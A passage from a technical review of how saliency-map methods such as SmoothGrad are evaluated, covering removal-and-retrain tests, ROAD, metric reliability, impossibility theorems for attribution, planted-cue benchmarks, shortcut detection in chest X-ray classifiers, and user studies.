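SmoothGrad does worse than random pixels everywhere in the table, and worse than the plain gradient it is meant to improve. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two variants that keep the fluctuations, do far better than random. The same is true on ImageNet, where removing 90% of pixels left accuracy at 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad, compared with 63.5% for random pixels.

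A map with no information about the classifier should do about as well as random pixels, so a method that does much worse must be systematically ranking informative pixels low. The likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the unsquared maps by signed value, from most positive to most negative. In the earlier example of a black ball on a white background, the entries on the ball were −10 and −8, so a signed ranking puts the ball last. Removing the first four of the six pixels then leaves only the ball, which a retrained network can easily identify.

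Ranking pixels by their signed gradient does not measure how much removing them matters, whichever end of the ranking comes first. Replacing pixels with the average colour darkens a white ball and brightens a black one, and both changes lower the score, although the derivatives have opposite signs. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked the signed maps in the opposite direction, by the negated gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared still did modestly better in their deletion test without retraining, scoring 0.157 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet against 0.179 for signed SmoothGrad (lower is better).

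Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map before ranking its pixels, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, lifted the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation slightly above random. Their table of accuracies doesn't include SmoothGrad ranked by absolute value, the form in which people usually see it. The famous result that SmoothGrad is no better than guessing therefore applies to a signed ranking and is little evidence about the usual heatmap.

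The statement that only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad outperform random removal is also not quite right. Besides the squared single maps, ordinary Guided Backpropagation beat random removal at 10% on all three datasets (58.5% against 60.1% on Birdsnap, with smaller gaps on the other two). SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation beat random removal at 10% and 30%. These margins are small compared with those of the two squared-type variants, so the statement is still broadly correct.

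### A different network

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the accuracy is measured on a network that did not produce the map. Suppose either the bird or the branch it sits on is enough to identify the species, and the original classifier relies only on the branch. A faithful map highlights the branch. A new network trained on images without the branch learns to use the bird, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly.

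Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They answer that accuracy will drop sharply once every redundant copy of the information has gone, which is one reason to test several levels of removal. They also argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. But "informative" can mean two things here, and their own demonstration on artificial data shows them coming apart. Each example in it is a list of 16 numbers,

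$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label is the sign of $z$. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four of the numbers carry the signal $z$. All 16 carry a much stronger disturbance $\eta$. The researchers fitted a linear model and tried the worst possible ranking, which lists the 12 uninformative numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after removal began, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 had gone, and Hooker and colleagues count this as the correct verdict.

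It is correct about the data. The original model, however, needs the uninformative numbers to subtract the disturbance. A version with two numbers makes this plain: if $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, then

$$10\,(x_1 - x_2) = z$$

On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but without it the score becomes $z + 10\eta$, which is mostly disturbance. A faithful map of this model would give the two inputs equal weight. In the 16-number experiment, a retrained model can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative numbers with one another, so it does not need the rest. The early fall in accuracy without retraining, which Hooker and colleagues treat as an artefact, at least partly reflected what the original model depended on.

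### The shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter. In its example, the task is to decide whether an object is in the left or right half of an image. A good map marks the object, and the program blanks it out. The retrained network can still tell which half the object was in from the position of the blank area, so it keeps its accuracy and the good map looks useless.

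They put the effect in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the program removed, and $x'$ the image after removal. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side is the information about the class available to the retrained network. The test is supposed to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information in the surviving pixels. The shape of the mask contributes $I(C;M)$. The subtracted term, $I(C;M \mid x')$, is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If a uniform filler makes the hole obvious, this term is zero because the altered image already reveals the mask. In the left-right example with such a filler, the surviving pixels hold 0 bits and the mask 1 bit, so the retrained network has 1 bit, enough for perfect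 accuracy. If the filling hid the hole completely, the subtracted term would be 1 bit and the total 0.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes less conspicuously, by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. They found that they could then skip the retraining without changing the results much, which cuts computation by up to 99% and means the test uses the original classifier. They call the procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". It also made rankings more consistent. Under the older procedures, the ranking of Integrated Gradients and its SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared versions depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, but under ROAD it was the same either way. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several later papers that also attribute problems with ROAR to its fixed filler.

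### Blurred maps and random rectangles

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left the reason for later research. The two methods may score well partly because removing a solid region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. If a network loses every second pixel of a wing, it can infer the missing ones from their neighbors, but it can't do this when the whole wing is gone.

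*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this with two controls that ignore the classifier. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The accuracies after retraining are for CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
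| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Masking a rectangle chosen without using the network or the image lowers accuracy about as much as SmoothGrad-Squared did on Birdsnap. The datasets differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but random pixels are too weak a baseline for a map made of solid patches. A better control would be a mask of the same shape taken from another photograph's map.

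In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps before ranking the pixels. They used ResNets on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and the maps included SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Blurring with a Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, which means that removing pixels in solid patches still gives better scores when the shape of the removed area is hidden. Many of the differences were small.

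Such blurring cannot add information about the network, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, because the filter uses only the map. Song and colleagues correctly conclude that a better ROAR result doesn't prove that a map carries more information about the model. But the blurred maps aren't necessarily less accurate. Averaging several thermometer readings adds no information either, yet the average is usually closer to the true temperature. The rectangle result is more damaging, because the rectangle contains no information about the network.

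Song and colleagues also give a small example in which knowing the data is enough to do well on the benchmark. An image has two random black-or-white pixels, and its label is the colour of the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect result whichever pixel the explained model uses, because the remaining pixel gives no information about the label.

### How well the tests agree

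If deletion tests measured faithfulness well, changing an arbitrary detail of the procedure should hardly affect which method wins. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this for a convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, with an edge detector as a control. SmoothGrad was not among them, but the tests they examined are the same ones that researchers apply to it. Their main measure is

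$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $f(x^{(k)})$ is the classifier's output after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. It is the original output minus the average output along the curve. The correct map of the four-pixel classifier would score 10 − 4 = 6.

Gradient times input ranked first when removed pixels were filled with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they were filled with random colours. The order of removal affected the ranking more than the filler did. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, so that a slow fall was better, the ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best methods. One cause is that filling a line of edge pixels with the average colour changes the edge's contrast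 without removing the edge. Another is that edge detectors give low values to large areas of even colour, which a classifier can lose without much harm.

Tomsett and colleagues also ranked the methods on each of 10,000 test images and measured how well the rankings agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had ranked consistently low, and to 0.13 when they also used random colours. The method with the best published average can therefore do worse than another on a large share of individual images. Low agreement doesn't prove that the measure is faulty, since one method may really work better for frogs and another for trucks. Either way, the average is a poor guide to any particular map. They stress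 that they studied a single network and that others may behave differently.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated the agreement check with SmoothGrad included, using a test that deletes nothing. They combined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of a map's positive importance fell on those two. For ResNet-50, the alpha was 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet and 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars. For VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. The test's reliability therefore depends on the network and the images, so anyone using it has to check it each time. Fresz and colleagues add that a map with a single bright pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly without being useful.

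### Questions that some maps cannot answer

The tests so far compare one map with another. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, instead ask whether a map lets someone answer a specific question about the model, such as whether the score would rise if a certain pixel became slightly brighter. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the entries of its map add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. It is linear if its map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps.

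The core of the proof is visible with a single pixel. Let its value be 0.5 and the baseline 0, and take two scores,

$$f(x) = 2x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & x \le 0.4 \\ 1.2 - 2(x - 0.4) & x > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

Both scores, $f$ and $g$, are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. With only one pixel, a complete method must assign that pixel the whole difference, so its map entry is 1 for both scores. But brightening the pixel raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Anyone who judges the effect of brightening from the map alone will give the same answer for both scores and be wrong about one. For an image with many pixels, the proof uses linearity to build a score as a sum of such single-pixel functions, each adjusted in the same way. Changing the function between the baseline and the image can always produce any desired map without affecting the function's behaviour near the image.

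To state the result in general, imagine a rule that turns a map into a yes or a no. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes across all the models for which yes is right, and its specificity is the lowest probability of answering no across those for which no is right. The theorem says that, if the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks easily are,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

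Someone who ignores the map and says yes with probability $p$ achieves $p + (1 - p) = 1$. In the worst case, methods that are both complete and linear can therefore do no better than guessing.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that these maps mislead for some networks, but not how often training produces such networks. It also concerns small changes near the image. In the one-pixel example, the map's entry of 1 correctly gives the drop in score when the pixel is set to black, under both $f$ and $g$, but the map fails to predict the effect of small changes. For networks in which pixels interact, even the effect of removing a pixel has no such simple answer.

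The theorem doesn't cover SmoothGrad because SmoothGrad isn't complete. In the two-pixel classifier used earlier, the SmoothGrad entries were 0.05 and about 0, which add up to 0.05, while the margin of the image differs from that of a black image by −0.005. In the one-pixel example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives 2 for $f$ and about −1.2 for $g$, so both signs are right. But being outside the theorem doesn't guarantee the right sign. The SmoothGrad map of the two-pixel classifier hardly depends on the ripple, so turning the ripple upside down reverses the sign of the slope for the second pixel but leaves the map practically unchanged. With a fixed noise level, the function can still change close to the image without noticeably changing the average gradient.

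By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is reliable if the change in question is small enough, though the gradient does not indicate how small that is. In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient of −2.61 implies that brightening the second pixel lowers the margin. This is true for one brightness step out of 255, but after two steps the ripple has passed its lowest point and the margin is higher than at the start.

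### Single pixels and whole regions

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks, where the worst case may not occur. They compared what each map implied about a single pixel with how the network responded when that pixel changed. On images, SmoothGrad also performed close to guessing, even though the theorem does not apply to it.

The finding agrees with one of Tomsett and colleagues' measurements. They altered 100 pixels of each image one at a time and calculated the correlation between a pixel's value in the map and the resulting change in output. The average correlation was close to zero for every method.

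Hardly anyone reads a saliency map one pixel at a time, though. People see a bright patch over the beak and conclude that the classifier uses the beak. A map that does poorly on single pixels can still do well on patches. Suppose all 400 pixels in a 20 by 20 patch push the score in the same direction, and the map has only a 55% chance of getting each pixel's sign right. If the errors are independent, the majority sign is right about 97% of the time. Errors in neighbouring pixels are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a test on scattered pixels can't show how large it is. SmoothGrad is especially poorly suited to questions about single pixels because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, in which every pixel changes at once.

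The theorem still applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP when their maps are read in patches. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features for the same reason. The total for a group fixes how much the score differs from the baseline, but not what the score does near the image. Whether patches are trustworthy for SmoothGrad is still a question for experiment, and the main experiments are removal tests, which have the faults described above.

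Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the classifier directly instead of using a map. Once someone has stated the question exactly, a program can make the relevant change many times, run the classifier on each altered image and count the results. Their paper shows that this repeated testing can outperform more complex attribution methods. Small effects can take many runs to measure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives about 18,400 runs for estimating an average change in probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. A SmoothGrad map takes 50 forward and backward passes and covers every pixel, but it has no comparable guarantee for any of them.

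The hard part is stating the question exactly, which was also the first problem with deletion tests. A program can't test whether the classifier uses the branch until someone decides whether to replace it with a grey patch, a blur, a different branch or plain sky. These choices can give different answers that are all correct. To find out how the classifier will behave on birds in other surroundings, the right replacements are photographs of the same bird in other surroundings, and a grey patch would measure something else.

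## When the cue a classifier uses is known, does the map show it?

With an ordinary photograph, researchers have no record of which parts a classifier relied on. They can set the cue in advance by planting it in the training images and making sure that nothing else predicts the label. They then check whether the saliency map marks the cue. Yona and Greenfeld applied the same principle when they challenged the randomization tests using digits with added shapes.

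### Planting a cue

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts with an imagined set of X-rays from a cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp on its images, and a general hospital, which does not. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so a classifier could learn to detect the timestamp. But it could learn to detect tumours instead, and then a map that did not highlight the timestamp would be correct.

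Their recipe removes this ambiguity in two steps. First, a program keeps each image's label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. With two classes, a classifier that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the original content doesn't help predict them. Second, the program changes part of each image according to its new label, for example by putting a watermark on every positive image. At $r = 0.5$, a classifier that labels 95% of new images correctly must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 random labels correctly is about $10^{-44}$.

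Without the first step, the map that the benchmark treats as correct can be wrong. In an earlier test by Adebayo and others, the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird, so the correct map was supposed to mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was also highly accurate when it saw only the animal.

The correct region must also include places where a cue could have been. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A classifier can use only the top edge and label an image negative when that edge has no watermark. A map that marks the empty top edge of a negative image is correct for this classifier, so the correct region should include both edges in every image.

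### How much of the map falls on the cue

The score is the share of the map's total absolute value that lies in the correct region $R$:

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's entry for pixel $i$. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on images of two easily confused bird species with random labels and one of five cues: blurring around the outside of the image, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, or a text watermark. They made maps for the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (50 copies, 15% noise), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

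The share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where a map of random numbers would score 40%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored lower than SHAP. Even SHAP's entries were only about 3.3 times as large inside the region as outside it.

A share of 100% is a severe standard for a map of sensitivities, however. Take an invented classifier with one watermark pixel $w$, which is either 0 or 1, and 100 background pixels $b_i$ between 0 and 1:

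$$m = 8(w - 0.5) + 0.05\sum_{i=1}^{100}(b_i - 0.5)$$

The watermark contributes +4 or −4 to the margin and the background contributes at most 2.5 in either direction, so the watermark always decides the answer. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give the watermark 8 and each background pixel 0.05. These values are exactly right, and they make the watermark 160 times as bright as any other pixel, but it accounts for only $8/13$, or 62%, of the map's total. Pixels that never change the answer can still make up a large part of a map when their small but real sensitivities are added together.

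In the same experiments, the share didn't rise reliably as a network's accuracy rose during training. This is harder to excuse, because the network must have been relying more on the cue. The share rose clearly for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was slight or erratic for the other methods and cues. Making the cue more visible didn't consistently help either. The maps were also better at highlighting the watermark's region in images that had a watermark than in images that didn't, although the network used that region for both answers.

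Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ so that the original picture kept some of its predictive value. Under the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, a perfect classifier's cue should then receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the attribution, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. The plain gradient followed this for watermarks, but only in images that contained one. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to train a network that has to use a known cue and check whether their chosen method finds it before they interpret the network they care about.

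### Four photographs in a grid

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele joined four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid, so the location of each class was known. In one version, the Grid Pointing Game, the photographs show four different classes, each of which the network recognises with at least 99% confidence when classifying its photograph separately. The score is the share of a map's positive entries that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so an evenly spread map scores 25%.

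The test used VGG11 and ResNet-18, both trained on ImageNet. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all scored poorly when computed for the pixels. Positive entries in their maps were nearly as likely to lie outside the right photograph as inside it.

This is not necessarily a fault in the plain gradient, which Rao and colleagues scored in absolute values. The network in this test scores every position in the grid and then averages the scores, so a pixel in a photograph of a bus has its own slope for the class "goldfinch". That slope need not be smaller than the slopes in the goldfinch photograph. The "goldfinch" score can therefore be sensitive to pixels in all four corners, even though its high value comes from one.

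That excuse doesn't apply to gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, which are meant to measure contributions. They may score poorly because large positive and negative entries lie side by side. Suppose the positive and negative entries add up to +100 and −80 on the goldfinch, and to +90 and −95 on the bus. Counting only the positive entries gives the goldfinch $100/190$, or 53%. If neighbouring entries cancel first, the goldfinch keeps +20 and the bus −5, so the goldfinch gets 100%. Blurring the finished maps has roughly this effect, and it greatly improved the scores of both methods on VGG11. On ResNet-18 it helped only Integrated Gradients.

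In their supplement, Rao and colleagues compared this blurring with SmoothGrad. They applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients and to gradient times input, with 15 noisy copies of each image and the best noise level they found between 1% and 30%. SmoothGrad scored clearly lower than blurring the map, except for gradient times input on ResNet-18. Averaging over noisy images therefore does not have the same effect as adding up neighbouring entries in the map. Rao and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad on the plain gradient, which is how it is usually applied.

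Grad-CAM's advantage in this game depends on the layer at which it is computed. It normally explains only the last part of the network, which is an easier task. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when computed at the same late layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the tests to seven networks and also found that scores tend to improve towards the final layer.

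It is uncertain which photographs a correct map should mark in this game, because the network processes the whole grid at once. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one can raise the score of the other, and a faithful map should mark both. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter test in which each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classifier at the end. The score for the top left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, even though the bottom right one shows the same class.

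In this stricter test the gradient methods were nearly perfect, while Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class. The gradient methods could hardly have failed, since the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. SmoothGrad averages these derivatives, so its value for such a pixel is also zero. The test can therefore rule out that a map marks pixels that cannot affect the output, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check how the map ranks the pixels that do.

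### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments know where the cue is, but someone checking a finished classifier usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied three planted shortcuts: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten dog breeds. Each shortcut marked a single class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

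Adding the cue to images without it confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcuts. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images it had assigned to other classes moved to the marked class. In the comparison networks, fewer than 10% moved.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and compared maps using SSIM, the measure of local visual structure. The table gives SmoothGrad's results. The "mask" is an ideal map that marks only the cue.

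| SSIM of SmoothGrad maps | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: network that relies on it, against the mask | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Tag: network that ignores it, against the mask | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Tag: the two networks, images without the tag | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Tag: the two networks, images with the tag | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Blur: network that relies on it, against the mask | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
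| Blur: the two networks, images without the blur | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Blur: the two networks, images with the blur | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first row that the maps can reveal a visible cue if the user already suspects it. The second row weakens this conclusion. For knees and dogs, SmoothGrad's maps resembled the mask almost as much when the network ignored the tag as when it used the tag, and the differences are within the reported errors. Only the hand X-rays show a clear difference. Adebayo and colleagues also warn of such false alarms.

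SSIM probably exaggerates the resemblance in both rows. The mask for a small tag is black almost everywhere, and SSIM scores two black patches as identical, so an all-black map could score above 0.9. The mask for a blurred background is bright over a large area, which a speckled map can hardly match. Part of the drop in score from tag to blur may therefore come from SSIM itself.

The third row represents someone who has only clean images. If the two networks' maps look alike, that person can't detect the shortcut from them. The values are fairly low, so the maps do differ, but this doesn't mean they reveal the shortcut, because Ye and Farnia found differences at least this large between ordinary networks from separate training runs.

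*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it offers a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Still, a difference between the maps of two networks is useful only to someone who has both, and a hospital with one classifier has no clean version to compare it with.

A map also can't highlight a tag in an image that has none, so someone has to choose an image with the cue and compute the map for the score of the class that the cue marks. If 1% of the available images carry the tag, a reviewer who inspects 20 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one tagged image.

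Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible shortcuts and the other did not. In both groups, the median answer with SmoothGrad maps was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the one with a shortcut. People who saw only the predictions gave the network with a shortcut a median of 4.

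The maps thus made people somewhat warier, but a median rating of 3 is not a rejection, and the warning didn't lower it. The only median below 3 came from people who had received the warning and used TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names, so the user has to think of the tag first.

### Why a tag is easier to find than a blur

A bright patch on a tag identifies the cue as well as its location. When the map highlights the background behind a dog, it shows only where the network is sensitive, and it looks much the same whether the cue is the background's sharpness, its colour or a fence.

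A cue spread over many pixels also appears fainter in the map. If a tag of 500 pixels and a background of 50,000 pixels have the same total sensitivity, the average value in the background is a hundredth of the average value in the tag.

Blur has a further problem, which an invented classifier makes exact. Let its score for the blurred class fall as neighbouring pixels in a row become more different:

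$$S(x) = -\sum_i (x_i - x_{i+1})^2, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = -2\,(2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1})$$

In a perfectly smooth stretch, where the brightness is constant or changes evenly, the derivative is zero. SmoothGrad also gives zero there, as it does for any pixel that already has the best value for the class, so both maps would be black over the area that decides the answer. SmoothGrad-Squared would show the area, because with 15% noise it gives each of these pixels $24\sigma^2 = 0.54$.

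SmoothGrad's noise can also hide the difference between blurred and sharp images. Suppose neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.1 in a sharp background and by 0.01 in a blurred one. Adding independent noise of 0.15 to every pixel raises these differences to 0.23 and 0.21. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient did about as badly on blur, so the noise is not the main cause of the poor results.

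### Chest X-rays with marks outside the lungs

Saliency maps have nevertheless helped to expose a real shortcut. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such classifiers for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like the earlier groups, they first used a dataset whose negative and positive images came from different sources. The negatives came from a single American hospital and the positives from a collection gathered from publications and websites, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the disease.

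The maps came from Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, not from SmoothGrad. Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline image with many, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly chosen baseline and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each entry estimates how much a pixel contributes to the difference between this image's output and the average output for the baselines.

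Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side, which were styled differently in the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues believe such methods provably mark important pixels, a stronger claim than Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem allows. But their argument doesn't depend on this claim, because they checked what the maps suggested in three other ways.

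They tested the classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals, where the classifiers lost half of their predictive performance. They also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to make positive X-rays look negative. The generators changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but often also added or removed the letters.

In the most direct check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. This lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised the log-odds for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, none lowered the positive image's output as much, and only four raised the negative image's output as much. Moving a patient's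 shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in images from the positive source, also raised the output more than nearly all random patches did.

This was an easy case for the maps. The letters are compact and visible, and anyone who knows COVID-19 affects the lungs can tell they are irrelevant. The classifier's accuracy also fell at other hospitals, which gave the researchers an independent reason to suspect a shortcut. Less visible shortcuts would be harder to find this way. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, even in images from new hospitals. A classifier could use either cue without losing accuracy there, and neither would show up in one obvious place on a map.

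*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* presents gradient maps without a follow-up test that alters the highlighted features. The maps highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lower lungs. The paper rightly calls the wires, tubes and annotations only possible shortcuts, since a map shows where to alter the image but not how the classifier's output would change.

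### Agreement with radiologists

Medical studies more often score a map by its overlap with an area a radiologist has outlined. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) did this for eight methods, including SmoothGrad, using outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and boxes around pneumonia. Its score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if the map ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it.

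| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier outlines, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight map methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline, which is the same for every patient, located both pneumothorax and pneumonia better than SmoothGrad did. SmoothGrad maps from a trained network matched the outlines no better than maps from a random network for pneumothorax, and worse for pneumonia.

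These are good reasons to follow Arun and colleagues' recommendation and locate disease with a network trained for that task instead of SmoothGrad. But these reasons don't show that the maps are unfaithful. The outline marks what a radiologist considers relevant, so overlap with it measures plausibility. Suppose a classifier recognises a pneumothorax by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would mark the tube and score badly because the outline surrounds the trapped air. A map that traced the air would score well even though it missed the cue the classifier used.

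Researchers still use such scores. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures how much its maps overlap with hand-drawn lungs. A low overlap can be a sign of a problem with the classifier, but a high one doesn't rule out a problem. *MedicalPatchNet* uses radiologists' masks to compare the built-in maps of a new classifier with Grad-CAM maps of a standard one. The two sets of maps explain different networks, so a closer match to the masks could mean that the new maps are more accurate or that the new classifier relies more on signs of disease.

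## Do saliency maps help people understand or predict a classifier?

A saliency map that matches a radiologist's outline may still be of no use to the radiologist. Researchers test whether maps are useful by giving them to people and measuring what those people can then do. The results depend on which of four outcomes the researchers measure.

Liking a map means finding it clear or reasonable. Trusting the model is an attitude toward the classifier, and more trust is an improvement only if the classifier deserves it. In the 2026 study of adversarially trained networks, students trusted the most accurate network least. Predicting the model means knowing how it will classify a new image. Catching its errors means noticing that a classification is wrong, or that the model relies on a cue that will fail elsewhere.

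People can rate a method's maps highly and still perform poorly with them. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) ran small surveys on nine methods, including SmoothGrad, with 20 to 25 responses each. In one survey, people saw an animal photograph with four maps, one for each of the network's top four classes, and picked the map for the true class. Grad-CAM did best, with 43.9% correct against 25% for guessing, and SmoothGrad scored below the plain gradient's 31.7%. In another survey, people rated whether a method's maps of several birds of one species focused on the same parts. Grad-CAM was rated lowest. FullGrad, a gradient method that also uses the network's intermediate layers, was rated highest by a clear margin, although people had picked its correct map only 23.7% of the time in the first survey.

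### Image or caption?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could tell from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the image or on a caption. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. In one training set, the word always named the object. In the others, random words replaced some or all of the correct ones. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied mainly on the image.

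Fifty online workers looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps of two of these networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random words. For four photographs at a time, they rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each person made six judgements, 300 in all, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the maps may have helped slightly or not at all.

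The workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the right cue, the other method's did not, so someone who consulted both would have had no way to tell which to believe.

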